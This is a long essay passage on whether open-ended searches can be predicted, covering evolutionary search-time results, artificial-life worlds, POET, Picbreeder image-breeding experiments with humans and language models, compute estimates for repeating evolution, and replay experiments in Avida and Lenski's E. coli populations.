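Real searches usually run out of time long before they have visited every possible state. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long evolution would take to find a genetic sequence with a new function. It treats fitness as height on a landscape where neighbouring sequences differ by one letter. In the main model, the landscape is flat except for a target region, which contains every sequence that differs from an ideal one in at most a set fraction of its letters. Outside that region, the population wanders at random.

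The answer depends on whether this share is above or below three quarters. Genetic sequences use four letters, so two random sequences differ at about three quarters of their positions, and random mutations push a sequence towards that distance from the ideal. Suppose half of the letters are wrong. Half of mutations then change a correct letter and make the sequence worse. Only one in six makes it better, because the other half change a wrong letter, and only one of the three possible replacements is right.

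The supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives the expected number of steps. The largest figures are extrapolations from shorter sequences.

| Share of letters that may be wrong | 100 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| One half | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁶⁵ |
| Three quarters | 183 | 2,666 |

Bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Running many searches in parallel over that time would hardly help. If 10²⁴ populations searched independently for the 1,000-letter target with half its letters free to vary, the chance of even one finding it would be below 10⁻²⁶.

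Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution avoids this problem through a "regeneration process" that repeatedly starts the search close to the target, for instance when an existing gene is copied by accident and the copy begins to mutate. If each new start is *k* mutations away from a target in a sequence of *L* letters, then at least one of about *L* × (4*L*)*ᵏ* attempts will almost certainly succeed. For 1,000 letters and two mutations, that is 16 billion attempts, a number that bacteria can easily reach. Most attempts drift away from the target and fail, so the number of new starts matters as much as how close they are.

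Claus Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, objects that the long times come from assuming a flat landscape. On a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak, evolution reaches the top in logarithmic time, and experiments have shown sophisticated new functions evolving within a few thousand generations. He also considers the regeneration process nearly tautological, because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it to.

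The theorem shows what would have to be true for evolution to be fast, though Wilke seems right that it can't show how long real evolution takes. Chatterjee and colleagues count the slope leading up to a peak as part of the target, so search time depends mainly on how far from the peak the slope begins. A designer who knew that distance for her own problem could state a minimum search time before the run. Dropping the objective wouldn't remove that minimum. An objective gives no direction on a flat landscape, and although novelty search can avoid places it has been, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try.

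Climbing can take too long even when there is a slope to follow. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied the NK model, in which a genome has *N* positions and the effect of each depends on *K* others. He proved that when *K* is at least 2, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every path of successive improvements is exponentially long. A population starting there could improve for billions of years without reaching even a local peak. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak quickly on all such landscapes.

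These results concern the worst cases, and many landscapes may be much easier. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a simulator for comparing easy and hard examples with Kaznatcheev's later work. Still, the worst cases show that fitness in a fixed environment need not visibly plateau, because improvement can continue longer than anyone could observe.

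*Evolvability* (2009), by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, gives a more general account of what evolution can find in reasonable time. In its model, an organism has to respond correctly to combinations of signals, and selection depends only on its average performance. Valiant calls a class of responses evolvable if a population can get close to any of them with a population size and number of generations that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

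One evolvable class contains rules such as "respond when signals A, C and F are all present", provided that each signal is present half of the time, independently of the others. A class that isn't evolvable contains rules such as "respond when an odd number of signals in this set are present", where the set can be any selection of the signals. Any two different rules of this type agree on exactly half of all signal combinations. An organism whose set is missing only one signal therefore performs no better than one whose set is completely wrong, so selection can't favor sets that are closer to the right one. Valiant's model selects for performance, so it doesn't directly cover novelty search.

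### Artificial worlds that level off

All of these limits are theoretical, and most artificial worlds have stopped producing anything interesting long before reaching them. The best-known example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray introduced around 1990. Its organisms are small programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and compete for space and processing time without being scored. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared that used their neighbours' copying code, followed by hosts that resisted them. But new kinds of organism didn't keep appearing as they have on Earth.

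In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emily Snyder and Norman Packard tried to measure this difference. They tracked how long new components persisted in two artificial worlds and how long animal families persisted in the fossil record. By their measure, adaptive activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds. Alastair Channon later reported that his artificial world, Geb, passed a version of the test. So levelling off is common but may not be universal, and passing a statistical test doesn't mean a world has produced anything as varied as life.

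POET, the algorithm that creates obstacle courses while it trains walkers to cross them, gives clearer evidence of the cause. The original version described each course with a few hand-picked numbers, such as stump height and gap width. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Because the network can grow during the run, it can in theory describe a landscape of any shape at any level of detail.

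The new courses had no fixed list of features to compare, so the program also had to measure their novelty another way. It ranked all the agents by how well they did on a course and counted the course as new if the ranking was unusual. A walker that keeps one leg raised, for instance, might come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps.

Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far and that some agent later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, when the runs ended. Each of these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

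Wang and colleagues blame the plateau on the old way of describing courses, which allowed only a few types of obstacle, and *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) gives the same explanation. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because Enhanced POET also changed how the program measured novelty and when it transferred agents. But when the researchers tried each change with the old courses, the program produced the same range of difficulty as before. The new measure of novelty needed about 82% more computation to do this, and the new transfer rule about 20% less. The description of the courses therefore seems the most likely cause.

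A designer could have predicted that the original POET would run out of new courses, because she had chosen the features and their maximum values. Predicting that this would happen at around 20,000 iterations would have been much harder. Progress in Wang and colleagues' own system slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, which they attribute to harder courses needing more training. They expect that this system will also eventually run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross, but they don't say when. They think the limit comes from the obstacle courses and regard the algorithm itself as arguably unbounded.

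### The computation needed to repeat evolution

Evolution on Earth kept producing new things for billions of years. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat that process. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in animals at any time, mostly in insects, and that a simulation would have to cover a billion years of evolution. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so a computer would need 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second to finish in one year. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models, they gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴.

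Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 draft report on forecasting advanced AI. She multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by about 10²⁵ operations per second in all nervous systems to get 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the year, so the two estimates are compatible.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, the largest figure it had then published for any model. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times as large. Artificial worlds use less computation than Grok 4's training did. An Enhanced POET run would use fewer than 10²⁰ operations even if each core performed 10¹¹ per second, which is a generous assumption. The fact that small worlds level off is therefore weak evidence about what a search on the scale of Earth would do.

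Both estimates could easily be too high or too low. They count only the activity of nervous systems and leave out the bodies, weather and chemistry that made some animals survive and others die. Simulating these in detail could take far more computation than simulating the brains. But most natural selection was for traits such as disease resistance, and an engineer looking for intelligence could leave much of that out.

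Observer selection could also make the estimate of 10⁴¹ operations too low. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one in a trillion planets like Earth. The people on that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded at the first attempt, because the planets where it failed have no observers. A computer that repeated one Earth's worth of evolution would then have only a one in a trillion chance of producing intelligence, so it would need about 10⁵³ operations on average to succeed.

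Shulman and Bostrom discuss this selection effect at length. One response is to look at abilities that evolved separately in several lineages, such as intelligence in octopuses, because our existence doesn't depend on other lineages having them. This provides evidence about how likely the steps after the lineages split were, but little about the earlier ones. How much the selection effect matters also depends on disputed theories of how to reason from one's own existence.

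These figures make it very unlikely that anyone will soon repeat evolution from scratch by brute force, but they don't limit what a search can find if it starts with knowledge that took evolution a long time to produce.

### When a language model proposes the variations

Most of the systems above have short rules and vary their candidates blindly. A language model trained on human text differs in both respects.

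The bound on description complexity still holds, but it excludes much less. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can contribute up to 64 billion bits to the description of the rule, compared with 73 bits from running for 10¹⁸ steps. For a designer trying to predict what such a search might produce, the contents of the model therefore matter much more than the length of the run.

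The results on search time assume that sequences change one letter at a time in a region that gives no direction. A language model can change many parts of a program together, and its training text contains solutions to many earlier problems, so it can repeatedly start near a good solution, much as in the regeneration process. If nothing in the text bears on a problem, though, its changes are guesses, and the long search times apply again. It is hard to tell beforehand how much the text contains about an unsolved problem, but AlphaEvolve's improvements on published mathematical records suggest that it sometimes contains enough.

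A language model's training text might also limit variety, as the hand-picked obstacle features did in POET. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the ability to set its own tasks, write code and store notes in files between runs. Left to itself over several runs, the model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for recognising square numbers. The researchers point out that such tasks are common in training data.

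Some of the repetition occurred simply because the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same one in the next run. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers told it to store each task with its actions and the outcome. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent changed its next task in response, but it didn't save the request and the effect soon wore off.

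This was an informal study of one small model, and Nachkov and colleagues think that training a model to choose its own tasks could improve the results considerably. The study doesn't show that larger models stop producing new ideas in the same way. One way to test that would be to run a larger model for months and keep a count like the one for Enhanced POET, including only tasks that none of the agent's earlier programs could already do. For the small model, at least, the kind of output was quite predictable, and anyone who had taught a beginners' programming course could have guessed several items on the list.

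## Whether Picbreeder's images can be reached by aiming at them

Stanley and Lehman's argument implies that some results are easier to find by accident than on purpose. Researchers can test this directly with Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures. Its records contain thousands of pictures that people found without a shared goal, so researchers can make one of them the objective of a search and see whether the search reaches it.

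### How Picbreeder works

A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 pictures and picked one or more that she liked. The program then made 15 more by varying her choices. When she was satisfied, she could publish a picture. Other visitors could then "branch" from it, breeding from her picture instead of from random ones. Stanley counts almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users in seven years.

A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, draws each picture. It takes a point's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and its distance from the centre, and returns the brightness or colour at that point. Running it for every point produces the picture. Its units compute simple functions such as sines, which repeat, and bell curves, which are symmetrical. For example, a unit that computes 2*e*^(−*x*²) − 1 gives 0.56 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. As long as the rest of the network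 receives *x* only through this unit, the left half of the picture will mirror the right half, whatever later mutations add.

The networks start with about five connections and grow through mutation, as in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments. Both used an algorithm called NEAT.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the published ancestors of one of Picbreeder's cars. The line runs from a face to an eye, then a frog, then the car. Someone who wanted a car would have had little reason to keep the frog. The site's best-known picture, a skull, similarly has ancestors that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

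### Evolving towards a known picture

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six pictures from the site again. They replaced the human user with a score for similarity to the target, but kept Picbreeder's networks and mutation code, so a failure would not mean that the networks were unable to draw the picture.

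The program compared brightness at 128 × 128 points, and also compared how brightness changed between neighbouring points. For each of these features it calculated

*d* = 1 − *e*^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

where *c* is the candidate's value and *t* the target's. The score was 1 minus the square of the average *d*, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. (Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average error of 5.75%. By the formula as printed, a uniform error of almost 14% would also pass, so the standard may have been looser than they thought.) Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures in each generation.

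| Target | Runs solved, of 20 | Generations in Picbreeder | Mean generations when solved | Connections in Picbreeder | Mean connections when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The number of generations users took to find a picture poorly predicted how hard it was to reach on purpose. They found the warp in five generations, fewer than they needed for the crescent, but no run reproduced it.

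Woolley and Stanley blame the objective. For roughly the first seven generations, the ancestors of the original eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that selects for similarity to the eye would discard them. The one run that did reproduce the eye reached pictures resembling it much earlier, then improved them piece by piece over thousands of generations.

A better similarity score might have worked, though Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate one would penalise the original ancestors even more heavily. They also tested their score on an easier version of the simplest target, where the program started with the right network structure and only had to adjust five weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. This shows that the score can guide a search when the structure is known, but it provides little evidence about the harder targets.

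Another possible cause is that the algorithm's settings favoured networks of a certain size. Woolley and Stanley show the final networks from 60 of the 120 runs, and all of them have between 15 and 34 connections, whatever the target. That is several times more than the simplest picture needs and only about half as many as the original skull's network used. The lack of larger networks would also fit the explanation based on deception, if extra connections rarely improved the score straight away.

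### Seventy-four generations against 30,000

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* contrasts the 74 generations in which users found the skull with the 20 failed runs of 30,000 generations each. It acknowledges that the interpretation of these results has been controversial.

The contrast with the skull's 74 generations makes aiming look worse than it should, because that count includes only the skull's own ancestors, and Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after users had found it. A fairer count would include all the pictures that users bred. Earle and colleagues have records of 9,758 published pictures and report an average session of about 22 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, that comes to roughly 3.2 million pictures, leaving out any sessions that ended without a publication. By comparison, one automated run evaluated up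 to 4.5 million.

Picbreeder's users together probably examined about as many pictures as a single automated run, and they published thousands of them. That is impressive, but nobody had asked them to produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley call it "virtually impossible" for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that this way of aiming usually fails, but not that a second Picbreeder would have succeeded.

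### Keeping different attempts

In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) proposed that the search fails because it throws away too much. They compared MAP-Elites, which can keep a promising picture that isn't the closest match, with a search that used only similarity to a target picture. According to Earle and colleagues' summary of the result, adding quality-diversity helps.

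MAP-Elites still aimed at the target, since similarity to it determined which candidate won each cell. The improvement therefore supports Stanley and Lehman's advice to preserve stepping stones, but not their doubts about having a target. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that few studies compare quality-diversity with searches with several objectives. Splitting a picture into regions and selecting for similarity in each, as Boldi and colleagues did with the chessboard, might work as well.

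### Gradient descent reaches the skull

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, uses much more information than a single score for each candidate. It calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights together.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, trained networks to reproduce three Picbreeder pictures: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first converted each Picbreeder network into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same picture. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. The trained networks reproduced all three pictures, and the new skull looked identical to the original.

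When the researchers trained the skull's original, sparser network without the conversion, all three attempts got stuck. So knowing the right connections wasn't enough, and could even be a handicap. Networks built only from ReLUs, the simple units common in modern neural networks, gave similar results, so the method didn't depend on Picbreeder's unusual mix of functions.

These results refute the strongest version of the claim, that a picture found without an objective can't be found with one. They also count against Woolley and Stanley's view that the problem is comparing pictures, because Kumar and colleagues' objective was a plain comparison of pixels. Gradient descent succeeded without the crescent or the dish, so whether a target is deceptive depends on the search method as well as on the score.

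### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

The two skulls look the same, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the networks behind them are organised very differently. They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents a single idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", which stores each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart.

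In the first of two kinds of test, the researchers drew each unit's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows a patchwork of irregular patterns and becomes symmetrical only in its final layer.

They also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing single weights in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

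The trained network might be well organised in some way that looking at single units doesn't reveal. To check this, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer in terms of its main directions of variation, which made the patterns look only slightly more orderly. When they also changed several weights together in random directions, the Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways, but the trained one didn't.

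This is good evidence that these particular networks differ, but weaker evidence that objectives cause the difference. The researchers examined only three pictures, all notable successes, and judged largely by eye how orderly their networks were. NEAT also grows its networks from small ones, while gradient descent starts with a full-sized network, so the objective is not the only difference between the two methods. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but think the lack of an objective may matter more, because Woolley and Stanley's runs used NEAT with an objective and produced bloated networks. But those runs also had thousands of generations to add connections, compared with a dozen or fewer for the originals.

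Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In their tests, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three when the same sum was about chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. By their own argument, though, behaviour doesn't reveal how a network is organised, so such examples can only be suggestive.

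If they are right about the pictures, a designer who reaches a target by a different route has less to build on. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network produces a winking skull. Its offspring are also easier to predict in one respect, because a small mutation will probably produce another fairly symmetrical skull. The lack of an objective made the skull hard to foresee, but once users had found it, its network made the next few steps more predictable.

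### Language models in place of users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In their main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the parents. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and each session lasted 20 generations and ended with one published picture. The researchers repeated every set-up with six random seeds and compared the archives on four measures:

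- Semantic recall is how closely the best picture for each of 1,824 everyday nouns matches that noun, according to a model that compares images with text.
- Visual coverage is how widely the pictures are spread, according to an image model.
- Semantic coverage is how widely short captions of the pictures are spread in meaning. A language model writes the captions.
- Tree balance is how evenly the family tree of published pictures branches.

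| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

By default, the models produced recognisable images almost as well as people did, but their images were hardly more varied than those from random choices. The archives were full of near-duplicates, such as dozens of slightly different foxes and fishbones. The low tree balance suggests that the models kept branching from the same few images.

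Making a quarter of the selection steps random increased variety without reducing semantic recall, though the pictures tended to be less refined. Giving the model more of its own history didn't reliably help. When it was given its previous ten steps, several runs filled up with nearly identical pictures of soda cans from above.

The researchers also tried giving the model a different personality in each session, from a list that another language model had written. One personality was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" and published many almost identical reddish squares. With only ten personalities, visual coverage fell slightly. With 1,000, visual coverage came close to the human level, and semantic coverage slightly exceeded the human level.

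That last result is less impressive because uninterpretable, noisy patterns made up 10 to 20% of these archives. Earle and colleagues liken them to adversarial images, which cause a model to detect something that isn't there. If the captioning model gave each pattern a different description, the patterns would have raised semantic coverage without adding anything a person would recognise. The human archive still looks more varied and evocative to people, and the measures capture this only partly.

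The replication had an objective too. The goal in the model's instructions was to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This is very broad, but it favours pictures that somebody can name, whereas Picbreeder's users could pick whatever appealed to them.

One of the models' lineages also ended in a car. Its published ancestors were an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, which look much more like steps towards a car than the face and frog on the users' route. This is a single example, and a model may label an image a dashboard when a person would see only a smudge, but it suggests that the route to a car need not be as strange as the one users took.

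Earle and colleagues also examined the network behind a skull from one of their runs. Changing its weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls, but changing a weight never neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. So a fairly orderly network may not require human taste. Because this skull also came from NEAT, the comparison can't separate the effect of the models' choices from NEAT's.

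### Whether anyone could have named the target

Woolley and Stanley, Gaier and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues all used a finished picture as the target. Kumar and colleagues' training needed the correct colour of each of 65,536 pixels. Before Picbreeder's users found the skull, someone could have supplied those colours only by drawing the skull themselves, much as Popper's engineer could describe the internet in full only by inventing it. The success of gradient descent therefore shows that the skull was reachable, but not that anyone could have set it as a target before it was found.

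A designer could still have named the kind of picture in advance. Skulls, butterflies and cars are familiar things, and it would have been reasonable to expect people breeding pictures to look for faces and animals. Earle and colleagues' list of 1,824 nouns works similarly, since someone can write it before a run and check the archive against it afterwards.

Deciding in advance what to breed doesn't seem to have helped Picbreeder users make it. Woolley and Stanley report that trying to breed a flower or a butterfly proved futile, while novices with no particular aim often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. They give no success rates, and the two groups had to meet different standards, since a beautiful fish would satisfy a user who wanted something appealing but not one who wanted a butterfly.

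A better test would give a search the word "butterfly" and no picture. The kind of model that Earle and colleagues used to measure semantic recall could score how well each candidate image matches the word. Researchers could then compare how often the search succeeds with how often butterflies turn up when nobody asks for them. If the search did well, a designer would only need to name the kind of thing she wanted, which is much easier than specifying every pixel.

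Even that test would be easier than the cases Stanley and Lehman care about most. People recognise a picture of a car because they have seen cars, and an image model can score the picture because its training data contained many of them. A new kind of invention may have no name to use as the search target and no examples from which a model could have learned to score it.

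## Whether repeated runs arrive at the same results

Picbreeder's users bred their pictures only once, so nobody knows whether skulls and cars would turn up again with different users. If they did, a designer could forecast them from the first run without understanding any of the steps that led to them. Biologists have long argued about whether life on Earth would produce similar results if it evolved again.

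### Replaying the tape

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after some point in the past, and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his prediction that any replay would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Gould doubted that a million replays would produce anything like humans, and he thought nobody could ever do the experiment.

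Biologists have since done many small versions of Gould's experiment, which Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) review in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. They point out that Gould described two different experiments. In one, life restarts from exactly the same conditions, and in the other, the starting conditions differ slightly. The word "contingency" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that identical starts may end differently, or that a result depends on earlier events that didn't have to happen. A result that is contingent in the second sense can still be easy to forecast for someone who knows the earlier events occurred. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* uses the word in this second sense, and reports that contingency was frequent even though separate populations of bacteria changed in strikingly similar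 ways.

Rerunning a deterministic program unchanged would only repeat the first run, so experimenters change the random seed. If they change it at the start, they get parallel runs, which show how often a result occurs. They can also save a run partway through and restart it from there with new seeds, which shows when the result became likely. Suppose a result appears in 5% of runs restarted from step 1,000 and in 60% of runs restarted from step 2,000. Then something that happened between those steps probably made the result more likely. Biologists can restart bacterial populations from earlier points too, by freezing samples and reviving them later.

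### Nineteen runs of one artificial world

In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam (1998) did 19 runs of an artificial world called Cosmos, changing only the random seed. Cosmos resembles Tierra, but its programs must collect energy to run. Each run began with 64 ancestors and lasted 300,000 time steps.

The researchers tracked twelve measures. Five, including population size and age at death, were very similar across runs. The other seven, including program length and the number of different types, showed trends. On these seven, each run differed significantly from about a third to a half of the other runs.

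Taylor and Hallam then compared how much each measure changed from one sample point to the next, and nearly all the differences disappeared. They conclude that the runs behave alike in general but that small differences accumulate until the outcomes diverge. This is plausible, but they took only ten sample points from each run, so their test could easily have missed real differences in the rates of change.

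Most of the improvements examined made a program shorter or better at collecting energy. Someone who had watched a few runs could therefore have predicted what kinds of improvement the next run would produce, but not how long its typical program would be at the end.

Taylor and Hallam also worked out how many runs an experimenter needs. If a rerun has at most a two-in-three chance of resembling the original, eight reruns have at least a 96% chance of including one that differs. They therefore recommend nine runs in total.

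### A complex function that evolved in 23 runs of 50

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) asked whether evolution would repeatedly produce something complicated. They used Avida, another world of self-copying programs. A program in Avida gets extra energy, and so reproduces faster, if it performs certain logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros.

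The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The organisms' only logic instruction was "nand", and EQU requires at least five uses of it. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, while the easiest functions doubled it.

Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations from the same ancestor, which could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of them, by widely varying routes. Counting only the generations in which an organism differed from its parent, the shortest route took 51 steps and the longest took 721, though in principle 16 mutations would have been enough. The organisms that first performed EQU used between 17 and 43 instructions to do so, and none of the eight simpler functions was present in every organism that gave rise to one of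 them.

Some of the steps reduced fitness. In one population, a mutation disabled one of the simplest functions and more than halved the organism's fitness. Only two organisms ever had this genome, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Anyone choosing promising organisms by current performance would probably have rejected all three mutants.

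This is possible because mutations interact. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if each mutation had the same effect on fitness regardless of the others, later changes wouldn't depend on earlier ones in any meaningful way.

The researchers also stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions in 36 further environments, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though those populations tried about three quarters more genomes on average. So EQU needed rewards for simpler functions, but no particular one or pair of them was essential. The designers didn't need to know the right order of steps, much as Boldi and colleagues didn't need to order their partial objectives.

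A forecaster could reasonably give EQU about a 46% chance of evolving in a 51st run with all the rewards, but this wouldn't help her predict the route. If the run rewarded only EQU, she could be fairly confident that it wouldn't evolve. Lenski and colleagues had expected it to evolve much less often in that case, because selection would not preserve the simpler functions.

How much a forecaster needs to know about a population's past depends on how similar its new environment is to its old one. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved digital organisms that had adapted to one environment into another. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness, more so when the two environments were similar than when they were very different.

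### Bacteria that evolved to use citrate

The best-known biological replays come from an experiment Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The populations live in flasks that contain a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Lenski writes on the experiment's website, The LTEE, that he chose a very simple environment to limit the opportunities for new functions, but that the bacteria proved him wrong. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use citrate. It was still the only one after 30 years, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

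The change might have required only a single, very rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have become possible only after earlier mutations in that population. To find out, in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted the population from samples frozen at different times. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them, although only a small minority of the replays did. The researchers concluded that some mutation had made the change more likely by generation 20,000.

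Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute this. They grew another strain of *E. coli*, K12, with citrate as its only source of carbon, and it repeatedly evolved the ability to use citrate within 12 to 100 generations. It also did so within two weeks in a mixture of glucose and citrate when they moved the bacteria to fresh flasks weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain has a broken gene that works in K12, so it needs an extra mutation to make full use of citrate. Minnich and Hovde think that if Lenski had chosen K12, all twelve populations would probably have evolved to use citrate quickly. They acknowledge that Lenski and others consider their experiments irrelevant to what happened in his flasks.

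Minnich and Hovde estimate the combined probability of the two necessary mutations at about 1 in 100 trillion. If that is right, finding no citrate users among 17 trillion early cells is unsurprising, and the comparison with later samples is the stronger evidence for a preparatory mutation. But their explanation also makes the result depend on history, because it starts from a gene that one strain had lost. Their experiments are better evidence that a success rate of one in twelve applies only to Lenski's strain and routine, since that rate would have been a very poor forecast for K12 under strong selection.

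### What recurs and what doesn't

Across many replay experiments, Blount and colleagues find that populations resemble each other most in overall fitness, less in the traits behind it, and least in their genetic changes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* similarly reports that history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits.

In search by computer, function is what a result does, code is how it is written, and the route is the series of steps that led to it. Each allows different forecasts when it recurs:

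- If only the function recurs, a designer can predict what a result will do in the conditions of the earlier runs. Its behaviour elsewhere may still surprise her. Blount and colleagues note that populations with similar fitness at home commonly differ more in other environments.
- If the code recurs too, she can test one copy in new conditions and expect the others to respond in the same way.
- If the route recurs, she can look for its early steps in a new run and estimate how close the run is to the result.

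The Avida populations evolved EQU by different routes and with different code, but some side effects recurred. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. A designer could therefore expect the next such mutation to destroy a simpler function, but would find it harder to predict which one.

Evolution has produced both convergence and divergence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues in *Evolution* (2010) that convergence makes evolution predictable. He cites the rotary motor that drives a microbe's tail, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. But woodpeckers extract grubs from dead wood with a beak, while the aye-aye, a lemur, does so with a finger. Blount and colleagues say that it is difficult to measure how common convergence is, and that a list of striking cases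 leaves out the failures to converge. They find that close relatives repeat each other most often, and that different outcomes become more likely as histories diverge.

### Discoveries made more than once

Nobody can rerun the history of science, but different people sometimes make the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that inventions depend more on the state of a culture than on individual genius. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 cases and proposed in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries are credited to only one person because others working on them stopped when they heard the discovery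 had been made.

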